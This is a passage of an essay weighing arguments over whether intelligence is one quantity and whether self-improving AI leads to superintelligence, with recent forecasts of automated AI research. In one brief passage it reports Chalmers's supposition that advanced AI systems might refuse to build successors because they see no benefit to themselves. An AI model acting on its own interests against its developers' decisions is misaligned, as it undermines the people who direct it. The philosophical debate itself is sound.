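This is just as valid as the original. It implies only that we must have some other reason for believing that people have general intelligence, not that they lack it. Maudlin holds a similar view. He thinks we are entitled to credit other people with intelligence because we know they are doing something similar to what we do, and that their behaviour alone would not justify it.

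The second premise is the weak point. If we replace LLMs with Block's lookup table, the premise is secure, but the conclusion is only that behaviour doesn't *guarantee* intelligence, which Chen and colleagues can accept. To show that behaviour is poor evidence in practice, the critic needs a real system that behaves intelligently but isn't intelligent, and must show that it isn't rather than assume it. Citing LLMs' mistakes won't help, because mistakes are behaviour, the kind of evidence the critic rejects. Citing their inner workings would be consistent, but nobody knows which inner workings general intelligence requires.

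Block considered what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He wasn't sure, but one possibility was that "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in people. People would then be intelligent however they worked, and the machine would be intelligent too. This definition would make the first premise hard to dispute but almost uninformative, because people would have general intelligence even if LeCun were right that they are highly specialised.

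Comparing people and LLMs one ability at a time is more useful than starting from the premise that people have general intelligence. Many people can explain a contract, write a working program or solve an olympiad problem, and the same kind of evidence shows that LLMs can too. People can also learn a new trade over several months and remember what they learned. We know this because we have watched them do it, but exam and olympiad results can't show that an LLM could do the same.

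## Does the argument for superintelligence need intelligence to be a single quantity?

Many people who think machines can match us also think they will go far beyond us. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make."

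Good's argument doesn't assume that intelligence is a single quantity. It supposes a machine that is better than everyone at every intellectual task, and from there it depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines. Later writers added the assumption of a single quantity, and many of the objections are to that assumption.

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

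1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will eventually exist, unless something prevents it.

He bases the first premise on the human brain and its evolution. For the second, he points out that engineers can usually improve a method once it works. This isn't true of every way of making an intelligent being. Getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children cleverer, and a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved.

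The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designers. But if the gains keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never reaches 22%.

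These percentages assume a scale of intelligence, and the choice of scale can decide the result. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure. On Legg and Hutter's measure, for instance, no agent can score higher than their ideal agent AIXI, whose score is finite, so intelligence in that sense can't grow without limit, however long machines keep improving. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also treated intelligence as a quantity in *Superintelligence* (2014), where its rate of growth equals the effort put into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve.

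### The line from mouse to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left-hand end and a long stretch to their right. He thinks most people instead picture a scale that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. If his picture is correct, a machine that improves steadily will spend a long time below human level and then pass the village idiot and Einstein almost at once.

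In his diagram of intelligence, Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein close together because their brains have the same parts and differ by a few genes at most. But similar brains can have very different abilities. Einstein discovered general relativity, and most people couldn't have done so in a thousand years. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram, he said Einstein should be far to the right. They could both be correct, since Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs and Hofstadter was presumably comparing achievements.

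Extending the line also doesn't show that any mind could exist on the added part. Yudkowsky puts planet-sized brains and other minds from science fiction on the right-hand side, but admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. Current AI systems don't fit at any single point on the line either, because they can prove famous conjectures but still have trouble with office software.

Psychologists already have a scale of general intelligence, g, on which people differ, so perhaps g could be the single quantity. The writer Sarah Constantin suggested that g might still make sense well beyond the highest level ever seen in people, though not all the way to infinity. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put this suggestion to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker accepts that g is real and useful, but he replied that it measures differences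 among people "within the restricted range they occupy" and can't usefully be extrapolated.

Pinker is right, as we can see from how IQ is scored. Testers set the average at 100 and assign other scores by how rare they are, not by counting something such as problems solved. An IQ of 160 means that about one person in 30,000 scores as high. By the same rule, an IQ of 200 would belong to one person in 76 billion, about nine times the number of people alive, and an IQ of 300 to one in roughly 10⁴⁰. There is nobody to compare with a machine at that level, so we couldn't tell from its IQ what it could do. Similarly, we couldn't work out how fast a motorbike would cover a course from the order in which runners finished a race on it.

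Pinker adds that old programs could beat any human at parts of an IQ test. A few lines of code can recall far more digits than a person can, but this doesn't help anyone cure cancer. Abilities that go together in people need not do so in machines. This doesn't put a limit on machines, though, because g can't show whether intelligence greater than Einstein's is possible.

### Apes, hunters and astrophysicists

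Supporters of the argument, such as Yudkowsky, often compare people with apes. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, yet only people build telescopes. If a modest change to the brain led to such a large gain in ability, another modest change might do the same.

This comparison gives the brain too much credit. People had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before they had accumulated enough knowledge to build a telescope. The change in the brain let people start accumulating knowledge, and that may be a threshold a species crosses only once, so a cleverer machine would not necessarily make a second jump of the same size. But AI systems can learn from everything people have written, and engineers can copy a trained system exactly, so machines could accumulate knowledge much faster than we did.

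The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2011, thinks accumulated know-how is the main reason to doubt that one machine will suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. In his view, the ability to get things done consists mostly of a vast number of small tools and pieces of knowledge that each help with only a few tasks and are spread across many people and firms. A machine that was good at improving itself would still have to acquire most of these one at a time or trade for them. He still accepts that machines could eventually surpass us. His objection to a sudden, local explosion is weaker than it was in 2011, because LLMs acquired a great deal of written know-how at once, though much know-how isn't written down.

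Rob Bensinger makes a different argument from evolution in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and very abstract mathematics. Natural selection never favoured anyone for being good at either. Human brains evolved to solve other problems, and the same abilities turned out to work for all the sciences. Bensinger acknowledges that human brains "aren't perfectly general."

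Bensinger expects machines that can do every science to overtake people very quickly. We can barely multiply multi-digit numbers in our heads, whereas a machine could in principle work with thousands of mathematical structures at once. Engineers can also design machines for science, which evolution never did with brains, and run them on more hardware. Bensinger points out that Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within a year. He thinks any one of several such advantages might be enough for machines to overtake people quickly.

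The Go example is unusual because a program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won each game. Results in mathematics, where AI has since advanced most, can also be checked automatically, but results in most sciences cannot.

Bensinger's argument relies on two facts about people. We can do astrophysics, which is evidence that one kind of mind can learn many sciences, and we do it clumsily, which is evidence that a machine could do better. Someone who denies that people have general intelligence, as LeCun does, can accept the second point and even strengthen it. If brains evolved for hunting and are poorly suited to physics, a machine built for physics should easily outperform us. But denying human generality does make it less likely that one machine will surpass us in every science at once.

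### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Pinker rejects the idea of intelligence as an all-purpose power. In an earlier exchange with Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), he defined intelligence as roughly the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On this definition, a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team that wants to win is stupid for one that wants to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and he expected no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets." He asked why anyone would care whether the best driverless car was also a good babysitter.

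Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence but gave an example he thought almost anyone would accept. A computer that simulated Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed, given what physicists knew in 1904, would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson added simulations of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, with thousands of copies of each running at the same speed. Together they would soon do most of the world's important thinking.

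The first of Pinker's three objections is that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein." In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity, and a machine that produced such advice in seconds wouldn't seem superintelligent. This is a fair objection to treating intelligence as a general substance that Einstein had a lot of. But Aaronson's group includes people with many different talents, so his argument doesn't depend on Einstein being good at everything.

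Pinker also argued that speed helps little in searching for scientific theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra detail doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold increase in speed allows only ten more details. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would already have the real Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. This seems right, since the real Einstein didn't search through every possible theory either.

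Pinker's best objection is that scientists have to wait for experiments. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," he wrote. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to experiments, making the thinking a thousand times faster only about halves the total time. Waiting for experiments would limit progress in medicine much more than in mathematics.

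In the later exchange, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which are easy to imagine but which no single mechanism could provide. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a device for playing music, ordering food, talking to friends and doing difficult calculations, since there seemed to be no reason to combine such different abilities until someone invented the computer. Claude is a similar case, since it works on mathematical problems and also writes software and essays.

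### Ahead on every dimension

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels can remember where they left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but they are worse than people at many other things. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

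The argument for superintelligence doesn't need intelligence to be a single quantity, because one mind can be better than another at every ability. This is rare among similar minds. If ten abilities were independent, one person would beat the other at all ten in only one of every 512 pairs of people. But it becomes common when the gap between minds is large. A healthy adult, for example, is better than a newborn at nearly everything.

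Kelly doubts that any single machine will reach this position, because engineers have to make trade-offs. After 200 years of industry, no single machine can do every physical task an average person can. But the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the constraints on human thought don't limit artificial superintelligences. A squirrel's brain has to fit in its skull, whereas a data centre can hold a chess program, a protein-folding program and a language model that calls on both. This combination only has to outperform people, even if a specialist program may still beat it at any given task.

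Kelly also thinks that intelligence must have limits, since no other physical quantity is infinite, and asks how we know that we aren't already at the maximum. In chess and Go we aren't, because machines now play better than any human. For thinking in general, Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit just recently. Aaronson adds that the width of the birth canal and the brain's energy use restricted the brain's size, and neither applies to a computer. Intelligence may well have a limit, but there is little reason to expect it at the human level.

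Like Pinker, Kelly emphasises that thinking is not enough to solve most problems, and he calls the opposite belief "thinkism". Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing papers, because many of the necessary experiments haven't been done.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers anticipated the objection that intelligence isn't one thing, and showed how to replace intelligence in the argument with two capacities, G and H. G is any capacity that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more. H is any capacity we care about that rises when G rises far enough. If people can create a system with more G than they have, and nothing gets in the way, G will explode and H will rise too.

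In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is a particular reasoning ability. They don't have to rise at the same rate. Suppose H becomes a hundred times greater only when G becomes a thousand times greater. If G grows by 10% per generation, H takes 73 generations to become a hundred times greater, instead of the 49 it would take if it rose at the same rate as G.

The two capacities don't even have to occur in the same system, because a system with a lot of G only has to be able to build something with a lot of H. Chalmers thinks design ability is unlikely to make a system happy, for example, but could help it create happy systems. Similarly, the engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could not have beaten those players themselves.

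This reply answers Pinker and Kelly's complaint about a single scale, since G can be an arbitrarily narrow skill. It also shows how little the argument depends on human general intelligence. Chalmers notes that the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level overall, provided it was good enough at improving itself. But once intelligence is replaced with two capacities, someone has to show that they are connected. Treating intelligence as a single quantity hid this assumption, because a machine with more of it would automatically be better at science, strategy and everything else that intelligence was supposed to include.

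### Substituting skill at AI research

The most natural candidate for G is skill at AI research, since AI researchers are the people who build AI systems. The argument then becomes:

1. AI systems will become better than people at AI research.
2. Each improvement in this skill will make the next one large enough, and quick enough, to keep the process going.
3. Systems with this skill will have other abilities that matter, or will build systems that do.
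4. Nobody will stop the process, and it won't run out of computing power, energy or money.
5. So AI systems will far exceed people in those other abilities.

Every premise here needs evidence, and the observation that people have general intelligence doesn't provide any. To show that machines will surpass human researchers, for example, someone has to compare the two at research.

Diminishing returns are the main threat to the claim that improvements will sustain one another. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argued that the singularity hypothesis, on which self-improving AI quickly becomes far more intelligent than people, rests on "implausible growth assumptions." In a later version of the paper, Thorstad calls the assumptions "undersupported" and argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the reasons for doubt. The later wording seems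 fairer because defending it doesn't require proof that growth will slow down, only the observation that nobody has shown it won't.

There is good evidence that research gets harder over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers. AI research could produce its own additional researchers in the form of AI systems, so the pace of progress would depend on whether this workforce grew faster than the difficulty of the research.

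Suppose that the first doubling of AI ability takes a year, and that each later doubling needs twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also triples the amount of research that AI can do in a month, the next two doublings take eight months and then a little over five. If each doubling increases that amount by a factor of only 1.5, they take 16 months and then 21. Progress therefore explodes in the first case but slows down in the second, even though the diminishing returns are the same.

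Chalmers suspects that returns might even increase, because modest differences between people can have large effects on what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, which an average person would not have done. But this example compares one exceptional person with others at a time when the invention was within reach, so it is weak evidence about machines that have already made the easier discoveries.

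AI researchers also have to run experiments. Training a model to find out whether an idea works takes time and computing power, however clever the researchers are. But they don't have to wait for cells to age, so the delays should be shorter than in medicine.

Skill at AI research is easier to connect with other abilities in some fields than in others. An AI that is excellent at AI research could probably build a better mathematician, but it would have more trouble building a good head teacher, because nobody can automatically score a head teacher's work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he has long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. If AI researchers, human or artificial, found a way to supply those abilities, many jobs would come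 within AI's reach at once. Until then, an AI that excels at AI research may not excel in many other fields.

Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle to superintelligence. People could decide to stop developing more advanced AI or prevent others from developing it. Advanced AI systems could also be unwilling to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they saw no benefit to themselves.

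### Forecasts about researchers and experts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now states its predictions in terms of jobs and tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) uses a milestone called Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) focuses on two later milestones. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters think the first milestone will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

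Their main evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They point out that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, as we would expect if employees also have to wait for experiments.

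The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3, with the same share due to AI, the AI-driven speed-up would be only about 1.2. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. They haven't reached a firm conclusion about why the model was wrong.

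Their forecast for AI researchers doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Another simple method, based on how much AI companies' staff say AI helps them, gives mid-2028. The forecast for experts in every field also requires machines to go from the best AI research to the best work in virtually everything within months. For that to happen, improvements would have to build on one another quickly and the skill would have to carry over to other fields.

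Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil still makes some near-term predictions that anyone can check without deciding what intelligence is. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
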